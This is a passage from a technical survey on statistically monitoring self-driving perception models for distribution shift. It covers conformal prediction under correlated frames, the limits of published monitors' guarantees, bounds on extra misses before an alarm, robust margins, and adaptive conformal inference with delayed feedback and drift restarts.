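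Residuals respond quickly to a change in the dynamics. If the noise that drives the autoregression doubles in standard deviation, the ln(A)/D formula gives a delay of 17 frames for A = 1,000,000, the same as for independent data. Residuals respond slowly to a constant offset, such as the one from a bent camera bracket. An offset of one standard deviation in the scores shifts the first residual by 2.3 standard deviations and every later one by only 0.23, which accounts for the 52 seconds.

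The dynamics model has to be accurate. If the engineers use 0.8 when the true value is 0.9, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is only 0.14, but it fades slowly as residuals get further apart in time, so a nominal 5% test on the mean of 100 residuals gives a false alarm about 30% of the time.

### Resampling blocks

Block methods correct the threshold and leave the data unchanged. Engineers cut a recording of healthy driving into blocks much longer than the correlation lasts, then use the variation between blocks to estimate how much an average of correlated data fluctuates.

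Zhai and colleagues use this idea to ask whether something is wrong when regions with a nominal coverage of 90% cover only 85% of the next stretch of data. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration frames and 200 new ones. If the frames are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage is 2.3 percentage points, and a shortfall of five points or more has a probability of about 2%. If the scores follow the autoregression with ρ = 0.9, the standard error is about 7 points, and the probability rises to about 25%.

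Their estimated standard error is σ̂ × √(1/n + 1/m), where m is the number of new cases and σ̂² is the variance of the block averages multiplied by the block length. They prove that this estimate is correct in the limit of long recordings with short-range dependence. The test needs a lot of healthy data. A recording of 1,000 frames has only ten blocks of 100, which raises the cut-off for a two-sided 5% test from 1.96 to about 2.4 standard errors. The test is also valid only for one stretch of data chosen in advance, so engineers who repeat it indefinitely still need a sequential threshold.

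In some processes, correlations fade too slowly for any block length to work in this way. In one of Zhai and colleagues' long-memory models, fluctuations in coverage can shrink as slowly as n^(−0.2), so halving them can take 32 times as much data instead of four times as much. The fluctuations also aren't normally distributed. Zhai and colleagues handle this by repeating the whole calibration and evaluation inside each block.

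### Betting on a conditional mean bound

Bets on losses don't require independence, but they do require the miss rate to be at most m given all earlier cases, and correlated frames can violate this condition. In the autoregression, the miss rate is 10% overall but about 70% after a miss. After a miss, the earlier factors of 3 for a miss and 0.78 for a hit therefore average 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 2.3, so the bettor profits although nothing has changed.

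Raising m enough to cover every possible past would make it useless, because a miss is almost certain after a very large error. It is better to use a larger unit, for example by placing one bet per pedestrian and defining the loss as the share of that person's frames in which the region misses them. If errors on different pedestrians are unrelated, a limit of 10% is valid again. The delay is then measured in pedestrians instead of frames.

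Engineers can check each remedy on recordings of healthy driving before they rely on it.

| Remedy | What must still hold | Sign of failure in healthy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning | Retained frames are nearly independent and the process is stationary | Alarms become rarer as the gap grows |
| Whole episodes | Episodes are independent draws under a fixed controller | Episodes from the same day or route resemble each other more than the rest |
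| Residuals | The dynamics model captures all predictable structure | Residuals, or their squares, correlate with earlier ones |
| Block resampling | Correlation fades well within one block, and there are many blocks | The estimated standard error keeps rising as blocks get longer |
| Conditional mean bound | The expected loss stays below m after every possible past | The average loss after a high loss is above m |

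### What published monitors prove

Researchers have built several monitors for cars and other physical systems with learned components, but the proofs for these monitors often cover less than a reader might assume.

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) monitors windows of 16 video frames. It trains a network to recognise how a window has been altered, for instance by doubling its speed, shuffling its frames or reversing them. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar driving than on familiar driving, so its error serves as the nonconformity score. Ranking this score among those of calibration windows gives a p-value, which is small when the new window is unusual. The monitor repeats this with 20 random alterations and combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. It flags the window if the result is below a chosen level.

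This design also uses the order of the frames. If a camera freezes on an ordinary image, the sequence looks wrong even though each frame looks normal. In simulated driving, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary windows, the monitor flagged fog and snow without delay and darkness after 1.4 windows on average.

Kaur and colleagues take one calibration window from each recorded drive so that the windows are independent. Their theorem limits the probability of a false flag for one new window. They state that a guarantee for a sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every window, which is too slow in real time. They therefore reuse one set. At a level of 5%, a drive with 125 overlapping windows would have about six false flags on average.

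Even the claim for one window has a gap, because Fisher's method needs independent p-values. The proof treats the 20 values as independent although they all come from the same window, and a window that is merely hard to classify could make all of them small. The weather experiment used 13 calibration drives, so no p-value could be below 1/14, and if all 20 values coincided, a nominal 5% test would flag 21% of ordinary windows. The actual dependence may be mild, since in a check with five p-values the average false-flag rate matched its target at every level from 5% to 50%, but that check used about 862 overlapping calibration windows instead of one per drive.

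A later extension, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), merges the results from all windows of a drive and claims a false-alarm limit for the whole drive. One of its merging rules is the Bonferroni method, which is valid however dependent the windows are. With 125 windows and a 5% limit, an alarm requires a p-value of 0.04% or less in at least one window. But the method requires each window's p-value to be valid, and those p-values still come from Fisher's method.

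Cai and Koutsoukos take a more empirical approach, introduced in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), whose abstract claims a well-calibrated false-alarm rate. The 2022 paper acknowledges that martingale methods don't apply directly to correlated inputs and that its p-values are not guaranteed to be independent or uniform. It uses the martingale formula as a score that grows when many p-values are small, without the guarantee from Ville's inequality.

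One version reconstructs each frame about ten times with a generative network, turns the reconstruction errors into p-values, and feeds the logarithm of the martingale into a CUSUM detector. Another applies the martingale formula to a sliding window of frames. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window length from the autocorrelation of the scores, whose average absolute value fell below 0.1 for windows longer than nine frames. Choosing the length this way doesn't make neighbouring frames within the window independent.

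They tested the emergency brake in 200 simulated runs, 92 of which included heavier rain than the training data. Each setting they report gave at most two false alarms in the 108 ordinary runs, and the average delay ranged from 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. They had chosen thresholds by searching for few false alarms and a delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same runs. If each ordinary run lasted about seven seconds, all 108 add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Even if there were no false alarms, we could not rule out a rate of about one every four minutes.

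### When the controller causes the shift

A controller can also change the distribution of the inputs while the camera, the perception model and the streets stay the same. Suppose the regions cover 95% of pedestrians within 20 metres and 80% of those farther away. If two thirds of pedestrians are near, coverage is 90%. If the car slows down after an alarm and 90% of the pedestrians it sees are then near, coverage rises to 93.5%. If a software update instead makes the car drive faster and two thirds of pedestrians are far away, coverage falls to 85%.

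The 90% guarantee therefore applies to the perception model together with a particular driving policy. Greenberg and Mannor state that their method requires a fixed policy and reference episodes recorded under it. Any monitor whose reference data come from the car's own driving has the same requirement.

This can trap a car in its fallback mode. If the monitor restarts after an alarm and compares slow driving with a calibration sample from normal driving, it raises another alarm, and the car never returns to normal speed. Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each simulation at the first alarm, so their false-alarm counts don't measure this problem. Engineers can avoid it by recording a separate reference sample for each driving mode, switching samples when the mode changes, and recording new samples after a policy update.

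Feedback can start before any alarm if the car drives more cautiously as evidence of a change builds up. The monitor then affects its own inputs, and a reference sample recorded without the monitor no longer represents unchanged conditions. A conditional bound on the loss works better here than the other remedies because it may hold regardless of what the car did earlier. But the engineers must justify the bound for every action the controller could take.

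Perception errors can compound in the same way. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's rainy runs, the estimated distance was wrong by almost nine metres, the controller braked too little, and the car hit the obstacle. Before the collision, the camera recorded close-up views at high speed that correct braking would never produce. In such a case, part of the shift comes from the rain and part from the car's response to it, and a monitor that receives only the images cannot separate the two.

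## Calculating what is lost between the change and the alarm

The loss from a late alarm is the number of extra misses before it sounds, which depends on how far coverage falls and how long the alarm takes.

### How far coverage can fall

A change affects coverage only through the score distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the old and new scores is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. The loss of coverage is the gap at the threshold, so it can't exceed the KS distance. Total variation distance compares the probabilities of every possible event, so it is at least as large:

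loss of coverage ≤ KS distance ≤ total variation distance.

This holds for the threshold the manufacturer shipped. If that threshold covers 88% under P and the KS distance is 0.05, it covers at least 83% under Q.

When the loose bracket doubles the spread of normally distributed sideways errors, the KS distance between the old and new error sizes is 0.32, and coverage falls by 0.31, from 90% to 59%. The bound is nearly exact in this case, but it can be far too high in others. When every error grows from 0.2 to 0.4 metres, as in the earlier example, the KS distance is 1 but coverage is unaffected.

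The bound is most useful when engineers apply it to scores rather than images. The total variation distance between day and night images is close to 1, so a bound computed from the images would allow coverage to fall to zero. The distance between their scores may still be small.

The argument assumes that all calibration cases come from P. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound that needs no assumption about the data. For each calibration case i, let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution of all n+1 scores in their original order and their distribution after the new case and case i swap places. Then

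coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d_1 + … + d_n)/(n + 1).

If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most 2v_i − v_i², where v_i is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. For example, if 200 of 1,000 calibration cases came from a test track with v_i = 0.3, and the other 800 came from the same road distribution as the new case, the bound guarantees coverage of about 80%.

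For a frozen calibration sample drawn entirely from P, the KS bound is tighter. At a distance of 0.1, it limits the loss to 10 points, while the swapping bound limits it to 19. The swapping bound can also be loose for correlated data. Barber and Pananjady point out that when neighbouring observations are strongly correlated, moving the latest one to an earlier place can change the joint distribution substantially, even if the process never changes.

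Barber and colleagues measured the loss of coverage in a simulation where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly twice in 2,000 cases. A standard conformal method that kept adding new cases to its data covered 83.5% of outcomes on average, against a target of 90%, and its coverage dropped steeply after each change. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, the same method covered 85.2%. After they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, it covered 89.9%.

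### Extra misses before the alarm

The number of extra misses is roughly the rise in the miss rate multiplied by the detection delay. With A = 1,000,000, a detector given both distributions takes about 17 frames to detect the shaking camera. At 0.31 extra misses per frame, that makes about five extra misses.

A general limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2). With a delay of about ln(A)/D,

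extra misses ≤ √(D/2) × ln(A)/D = ln(A)/√(2D).

This limit grows as D shrinks, so small shifts can do more total harm than large ones. Cutting D to a quarter halves the largest possible loss per frame but quadruples the delay, which doubles the total.

The length of the mission eventually stops this growth, because the car can't accumulate misses after it has parked. Over a mission of H frames, the worst shift is one whose delay just fills the mission, with D = ln(A)/H. Substituting this value gives

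worst-case extra misses ≈ √(H × ln(A)/2).

For one hour at ten frames per second, H is 36,000. With A = 1,000,000, the worst case adds about 500 misses, or 1.4 percentage points, to the 3,600 that the designers allowed for.

The table shows the same reasoning for a monitor that counts misses, assuming one labelled pedestrian per frame and a change at the start of the hour. The last column gives the limit from Pinsker's inequality.

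| Miss rate after the change | Time to alarm | Extra misses in the hour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | more than an hour | 180 | 298 |
| 11% | 43 minutes | 256 | 420 |
| 12% | 11 minutes | 131 | 213 |
| 20% | 31 seconds | 31 | 46 |
| 50% | 2.7 seconds | 11 | 14 |

The worst case for this monitor is a miss rate of about 10.8%, which means roughly 300 extra misses. That is below 500 because Pinsker's inequality is tightest for events with probability near one half, and misses are rarer.

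If N changes occur during the mission and the engineers recalibrate after each alarm, the worst case grows to about √(N × H × ln(A)/2). Liang and colleagues prove the same square-root growth for the total coverage error of their recalibrating method, and show that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

Gradual changes require a different formula. Suppose dirt on the lens moves the score distribution by a total variation distance of 0.0001 per frame, always in the same direction. The evidence builds slowly at first, then faster and faster. A detector programmed with the course of the drift would raise an alarm within about 1,300 frames. By then, coverage could have fallen by 13 points, causing about 80 extra misses.

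### Where the calculation fails

The figure of 500 is a first-order estimate that assumes independent frames, a detector whose delay is close to the ln(A)/D limit, and a monitored score that determines whether the region misses. It is also an average, so a single drive can do worse.

Correlation raises the figure sharply. If the engineers keep only every 44th frame so that the frames are nearly independent, the monitor has 818 observations per hour instead of 36,000. With the same false-alarm rate per hour, the worst case rises to about 2,800 extra misses, or 7.8 points.

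A badly tuned detector can also exceed the limit. For example, if the mean of a normally distributed score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the miss rate rises from 10% to 11.9%. A CUSUM detector tuned to this shift would allow about 50 extra misses. One tuned to a shift of one standard deviation would probably raise no alarm for the whole hour and allow about 650.

The most serious failure occurs when the monitor can't detect the change. Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the miss rate only if D measures the evidence in the same quantity that determines a miss. If a camera tilts and the monitor tracks its inputs, D may be close to zero. The delay then has no limit, while the miss rate could rise to 100%. That would add 32,400 misses in one hour, whatever the choice of A.

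An average is also of little use when one failure is fatal. Suppose a change adds a 1% risk of a fatal collision to every frame, and the alarm comes after 30 frames. The expected number of fatal collisions is only 0.3, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. An alarm triggered by the failures themselves would come too late. By the ln(A)/D formula, a detector that allows one false alarm per 1,000 failures at the ordinary rate needs about five new failures to detect a tenfold rise in that rate.

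The coverage bounds are also less useful when the permitted failure rate, α, is very small. Barber and colleagues note that the coverage loss is added to α, so it can be a large relative increase. If α is 1 in 100,000, a total variation distance of 0.001 allows a failure rate about 100 times higher.

### What silence supports

The false-alarm guarantee does not limit missed changes. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the monitor would have raised one if something were wrong.

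In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) trained a neural network to classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, and monitored which edges it relied on, without using labels. In runs where a pattern that the network used was gradually removed, the monitor's alarm typically came 13 steps before coverage collapsed, early enough to be useful. But in 30 runs where the background density of edges increased, coverage collapsed every time and the monitor never raised an alarm. It also raised no alarm in 30 runs with a harmless change, so the absence of an alarm could not distinguish a harmless change from a collapse in coverage.

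A second monitor, which tracked how the network's reliance was spread over different kinds of edges, did detect the change in density. Adding a different kind of monitor can therefore catch some changes that the first one misses. Neither monitor could warn of a sudden failure in advance. When the patterns collapsed all at once, the first monitor's alarm came a median of one step after coverage had collapsed.

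The longer a detectable change goes without triggering an alarm, the smaller it is likely to be. A shift that began d frames ago has typically triggered an alarm if D is above ln(A)/d. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift still undetected after d frames has therefore raised the miss rate by at most about √(ln(A)/(2d)). The table lists this limit for A = 1,000,000.

| Time since the change | Largest rise in the miss rate that typically remains undetected |
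|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 26 points |
| 1 minute | 11 points |
| 10 minutes | 3.4 points |
| 1 hour | 1.4 points |

At exactly this limit, the detector has only about a 50% chance of having raised an alarm. For a 99% chance, the limits need to be about 50% larger. Nobody knows when a change began, so an hour without an alarm does not rule out a large change in the last few seconds.

How far the absence of an alarm can be trusted also depends on how often changes occur. Suppose visible changes occur once per 1,000 hours and take 4.6 minutes to detect. At a random moment, the chance that one is under way and undetected is about 0.008%. Suppose invisible changes are ten times rarer but last until someone finds them by other means. After 1,000 hours of driving, the chance that the car has had one is about 10%, even if the monitor has raised no alarm.

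While no alarm has sounded, engineers may claim that a large, lasting change is unlikely, provided they have shown that the monitor can detect that kind of change. They may not claim that coverage is 90%, because claims about coverage need direct evidence. If the regions missed 100 of 1,000 independent, randomly chosen pedestrians, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the average miss rate over that period was below 13.9%. Engineers who update this figure continuously need a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, such as the one in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

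### Systems that are already shifted at deployment

A car may never operate under P, for example because its manufacturer calibrated it in a simulator or in a city with wider streets. The change time is then zero, and the alarm can only signal a problem that has existed since the first frame.

Barber and colleagues, for example, predicted the change in each county's Democratic vote in the 2020 US presidential election, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957. This split imitates election night, when eastern counties tend to report first. A standard conformal method covered only 74.3% of the counties it predicted. A monitor would have had no earlier period of good coverage to compare them with.

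A detector can still find such a shift if it compares the stream with a fixed calibration sample, within Kuang and Xia's limits for a sample of that size, but not if it compares the stream only with its own past. Engineers create the same problem if they use the first weeks of deployment as the reference, because the reference then includes the shift.

The remedy is to run an acceptance test before anyone relies on the guarantee. With a safety driver at the wheel, the car records the true positions of about 600 independent pedestrians in the new city. If the regions miss 10% of these positions, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate there is below 15%. Monitoring for later changes can then begin.

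### Widening the regions in advance

Robust conformal prediction protects against a limited shift without having to detect it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that gives valid coverage for every new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. The distance is an f-divergence, a family that includes total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence.

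Let the budget B be the largest total variation distance that the designers want to cover. A shift within this budget lowers coverage by at most B, so they aim for coverage of 1 − α + B on the calibration data. The threshold becomes the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α+B)⌉. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and B = 0.05, that is the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use such margins to predict whether a machine will meet a requirement written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. In one example, an aircraft must stay above 60 feet throughout a manoeuvre. They calibrated on 2,000 simulated flights and then increased the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet. For a target of 80% coverage and a budget of 0.142, the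 method used roughly the 94% quantile. Over 50 repetitions, a direct prediction of how well the flight would meet the requirement reached 80% coverage only with the robust margin. A more interpretable version, which bounds each part of the requirement separately, reached it even without the margin because its bounds were already cautious.

Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector at a moderate speed and then put it down. The shift moved the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each horizontal direction. The budgets were 0.051 and 0.076. The follow-up *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same margin to requirements that also involve space.

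The budget is the weak point, because the guarantee holds only if the designers know an upper limit on the shift. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing scores from the old and new conditions, which designers can't do before they have data from the new conditions. They explain that they used the estimate to validate the method, and that in practice the budget can be a tuning parameter. With total variation distance, the budget B must also stay below the permitted failure rate α, because the region becomes infinite once B reaches α. A permitted failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires a budget below 0.00001, which allows for almost no shift.

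More information about the shift can make the margin smaller. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between input and outcome, whereas a single budget for both would have to cover the worst combination. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot moving among other agents. The robot's planner observes a condition such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic calibration data for that condition, so the robust margin has to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and reality.

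### Combining a margin with a monitor

A margin works well with a monitor because it absorbs the small shifts that take longest to detect. With a budget of B, a shift at total variation distance v raises the miss rate above 10% by at most v − B. By Pinsker's inequality, its D is at least 2v², so the delay is at most about ln(A)/(2v²). Multiplying these two bounds limits the expected number of extra misses before the alarm. The product is largest at v = 2B, where it equals ln(A)/(8B), and this limit no longer depends on the length of the mission.

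The table shows the effect for A = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000. The radii are calculated assuming that position errors are normally distributed with the same spread in both directions and that the ordinary radius is 0.8 metres.

| Budget B | Rank of the threshold | Radius of the disc | Worst-case extra misses per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 901 | 0.80 m | 500 in one hour, more on longer drives |
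| 0.01 | 911 | 0.82 m | 173 |
| 0.03 | 931 | 0.86 m | 58 |
| 0.05 | 951 | 0.91 m | 35 |
| 0.08 | 981 | 1.04 m | 22 |

Adding 11 centimetres to the radius cuts the worst case from 500 extra misses to about 35, under the same assumptions. The monitor must raise an alarm at any change in the scores, including changes that the margin already covers. If the engineers avoid those alarms by testing only whether the miss rate exceeds 10%, shifts just beyond the budget take a very long time to detect, and the worst case again grows with the square root of the mission length.

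### Delaying commitment and timing the fallback

Some systems can wait before they act on a prediction, although a car deciding whether to brake can't. If a company uses the car's pedestrian positions to update a map, it can hold each update for ten minutes and discard it if an alarm sounds. A shift that the monitor typically detects within ten minutes then does little harm, because most of the affected updates have not been published. A shift that typically goes undetected for that long raises the miss rate by at most about 3.4 points, according to the table on silence.

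The controller can, however, always keep a safe fallback plan ready. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller recalculates both its main plan and a fallback plan at every step. The fallback reaches a set of safe states within a fixed number of steps, as long as disturbances and perception errors stay within stated limits. When the monitor raises an alarm, the controller switches to the most recent fallback. The proof that a fallback is always available assumes that the monitor has not missed a perception fault before the alarm.

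A change detector can't meet that condition, because it always needs some evidence before it raises an alarm. The fallback must therefore remain safe even if it starts late. About half of all alarms take longer than the average delay, so the average is the wrong basis for judging whether the fallback is safe. For a shift of one standard deviation, a correctly tuned CUSUM detector with a threshold of ln(1,000,000) takes 2.8 seconds on average, but 1% of alarms take longer than about 6 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 83 metres in 6 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 3.5 seconds, so the car would have to stay out of danger for 9.5 seconds without reliable regions.

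For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the 99th percentile of the delay is about ten minutes, which is too long for any braking plan to cover, so a margin has to absorb shifts of that size. With B = 0.05 and a normally distributed score, coverage stays above 90% until the mean has moved by 0.36 standard deviations. At that shift, the 99th percentile of the delay is about 46 seconds, but few extra misses occur during the wait because coverage is only just below 90%. Larger shifts trigger the alarm sooner.

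## Choosing between stopping at an alarm and adapting continuously

A fallback plan suits only systems that can stop. A power company still needs a forecast of tomorrow's demand after the pattern of demand has changed. Its forecasting system can keep running and adjust the size of its prediction regions as outcomes fall outside them. The best-known method for this is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candes introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021).

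### The update and its long-run bound

ACI replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level α_t that changes after every case.

1. For case t, set the threshold at the (1 − α_t) quantile of the calibration scores. If α_t is zero or less, output every possible position. If it is 1 or more, output an empty region.
2. When the true outcome arrives, let e_t be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.
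3. Update the level: α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − e_t), where η is the step size.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next region. Each hit raises the level by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from the limited range of the level.

1. The level never falls below −η. At or below zero, the region contains every position, so the next case is a hit and the level rises. The level can enter this range only from above zero, in a single step smaller than η.
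2. By the same reasoning, the level never exceeds 1 + η, because an empty region always misses.
3. Adding up T updates gives α_{T+1} − α₁ = η × (αT − number of misses).
4. By the first two steps, the left side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η in size. Dividing by ηT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT).

For η = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000. The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses.

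The bound is much tighter for excess misses, which are the ones that matter for planning. The number of misses can exceed αT only if the level has fallen, and the level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005. The excess is therefore at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses, however long the car drives. Lin and colleagues use this one-sided bound in their safety monitor.

### What the average leaves out

The bound doesn't limit the miss rate at any particular moment. Suppose a stretch of easy traffic raises the level to 0.5, so that each disc is only as large as the median calibration error. When ordinary traffic returns, the car at first misses half of all pedestrians. The level must fall by 0.4, which takes 80 more misses than a 10% rate would produce. The long-run average is still correct, because the easy stretch had 80 fewer misses than a 10% rate would have produced.

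Useless regions can also satisfy the bound. Suppose a badly tilted camera makes every position error larger than the largest calibration error. After 23 misses in a row, the level drops below zero and the region covers the whole road. From then on, ACI outputs nine whole-road regions for every disc that misses. Coverage settles at exactly 90%, but the regions give the planner no useful information about where anyone is.

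### How quickly the regions recover

Suppose regions start missing three times as often at every level, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. ACI must lower its level from 0.1 to 0.033 to bring the miss rate back to 10%. On average, each case closes a fraction 3η of the remaining gap. With η = 0.005, the excess miss rate halves every 46 cases, so the miss rate is about 18% after 60 cases and 11% after 200.

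By the third step of the proof, ACI's total number of extra misses is the fall in the level divided by η, or about 13. The betting detector takes about 60 labelled cases to raise an alarm, during which the car has 12 extra misses. ACI has about 8 in the same period and 5 more afterwards. The two approaches therefore do similar harm in this example, but the detector ends with the car stopped and ACI ends with wider regions.

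A larger step size speeds up the correction but makes coverage less steady when nothing has changed. The table assumes independent cases and a large calibration sample.

| Step size η | Cases until the excess halves | Extra misses in total | Typical fluctuation in coverage without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 67 | 0.7 points |
| 0.005 | 46 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| 0.02 | 11 | 3 | 3.0 points |

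*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) describes the same trade-off and lists several variants that choose the step size automatically. Some run copies of ACI with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have recently performed better. Conformal PID control is based on the controllers that regulate industrial machinery. It responds to the latest miss and to the accumulated excess of misses, and it can also add a forecast of the next score.

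Jun and Ohn's method recalculates all past errors with the latest model whenever a new case arrives, so that the calibration scores match current conditions. Its intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods, with coverage near the target. The fast version works only for models such as kernel ridge regression, where a formula gives the effect of leaving out one case, so it would not work for an ordinary camera network.

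Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, argue that reactive methods, including ACI and conformal PID control, inevitably miss too often just after a change and compensate later, even though many changes are predictable, such as day to night. Their method keeps a separate level and separate scores for each operating state, and uses a model to predict the next state. A wrong prediction slows adaptation but doesn't break the long-run guarantee. The method would help the car at dusk, but not when someone knocks the camera bracket, because the model can't predict that change.

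### Late outcomes

ACI assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when it arrives d cases later. The update becomes

α_{t+d} = α_t + η(α − e_t).

Each level depends only on the one d cases before it, so the stream splits into d interleaved ACI sequences, each of which satisfies the original bound for its own cases. Adding up these d bounds gives a total bound d times as large. If the car measures a pedestrian's true position 20 frames late, the limit of 21 excess misses becomes 420. The two-sided bound after 10,000 frames becomes 0.36, which is of no practical use.

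The correction also slows down, because each sequence updates only once every 20 frames. With a frozen calibration sample, the excess miss rate then halves every 920 frames instead of every 46. A detector with the same late outcomes would raise its alarm only 20 frames later than before. Late outcomes therefore favour detection much more than the original comparison suggests.

El Halabi and Brandt also examine when a delay matters by dividing it by the process's memory, the time over which the dependence in the prediction errors fades. In an autoregression with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames, the correlation falls by a factor of e in about 9.5 frames, so a delay of 20 frames gives a ratio of about 2. In simulations of autoregressions, this ratio largely explained how well the intervals performed. It explained less when the size of the errors varied over time or the process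 switched between hidden states.

### The cost of enforcing the average

A strict long-run guarantee makes coverage worse when the data distribution never changes. In 10,000 independent cases, a region with exactly 90% coverage has 1,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 30. About one time in four, the count exceeds 1,000 by more than 21. ACI with η = 0.005 always keeps the excess at or below 21, so it must sometimes widen regions that were already the right size.

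Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate how much enforcing long-run coverage worsens coverage on independent data from one distribution. They require the share of misses to stay within κT^(−β) of α on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means a stricter rule. ACI with a constant step size satisfies the strictest version, β = 1. For the independent data, they add up, over all cases, the gap between 90% and the true coverage given the past. They prove that the smallest total any method that meets this requirement can guarantee grows as T^max(1/2, β).

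Split conformal prediction already accumulates an error of order √T because it estimates its threshold from data. Only stricter rules, those with β above ½, therefore worsen the rate. ACI accumulates more error than necessary. Its total error grows as T^((1+β)/2) when its step sizes shrink at the rate matched to a given β below 1. For β = ½ and T = 10,000, that is 1,000 compared with an achievable 100, ignoring constants.

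Gui and colleagues reach the achievable rate by using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the miss count would otherwise leave the permitted range. With β = ½ and κ = 1, the count after 10,000 cases may differ from 1,000 by up to 100. That is more than three standard deviations, so overrides at that point would be rare if nothing had changed.

### Detecting drift and restarting the calibration

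Liang and colleagues combine detection with adaptation. They measure performance by regret, which adds up the same gaps in coverage while allowing the distribution to change:

regret = sum over t of E|P(region t covers the outcome, given the past) − (1 − α)|.

When the gap from target coverage is measured at each time, excess coverage at one time cannot offset a shortfall at another, as it can in the long-run average. For a 90% target, a method that outputs the whole road with probability 90% and an empty region otherwise has perfect average coverage. But its coverage is 10 points too high nine times in ten and 90 points too low the rest of the time, so its average absolute gap is 18 points.

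Their method, DriftOCP, works in rounds.

1. The first round lasts 3 cases, and each later round is three times as long as the one before. The threshold stays fixed within a round and comes from the scores of the previous round.
2. After each case, consider every possible starting point in the current round. Count the hits since then, subtract 90% of the number of cases, and divide by the square root of that number.
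3. If any of these values exceeds a limit σ in size, declare a drift and begin again with a round of 3 cases. The old threshold stays in use until that round ends.

Checking every starting point matters when the miss rate swings above and below 10%, because periods above 10% and periods below it could cancel out in a count from a single starting point.

For N sudden changes, regret grows roughly as √((N + 1)T), like the worst-case number of extra misses before an alarm. Gradual drift is harder. Let K be the sum of the KS distances between successive score distributions. Regret then grows as

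√T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The second term comes from balancing two errors. A threshold based on the last w scores has a sampling error of about 1/√w and a drift error of about wK/T. The two are equal when w is (T/K)^(2/3). For T = 10,000 and K = 0.5, the best window is about 740 cases, and each error is about 3.7 percentage points. A single sudden change, however large, would add only about 1.4 points of error per case on average. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method based on past scores can achieve a better rate for gradual drift or for sudden changes.

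These rates leave out constants that matter greatly here. The proof sets σ to 24√ln(4t) for a round that starts at case t. After 10,000 cases, σ is about 78, and the test would need more than 7,500 cases to declare a drift even if every region missed. Liang and colleagues used σ = 4 in their experiments. With this value, the test takes about 400 cases to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30%, if the current round lasts that long. That delay allows 80 extra misses, compared with 12 for the betting detector.

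The restart also has a drawback, because its first thresholds come from very few scores. If engineers use the smallest threshold that fits the rule, average coverage is 75% in the second round, 80% in the third, 86% in the fourth and 89% in the fifth. This leads to about 10 extra misses over the 360 cases in these rounds.

Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with a version of ACI that moves the threshold directly, using three constant step sizes and two that shrank over time. The experiments used simulated streams of 10,000 cases and a random forest trained on 500. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 and later to 3.5. In two others, either the average outcome or the noise level drifted steadily, and in the last nothing changed.

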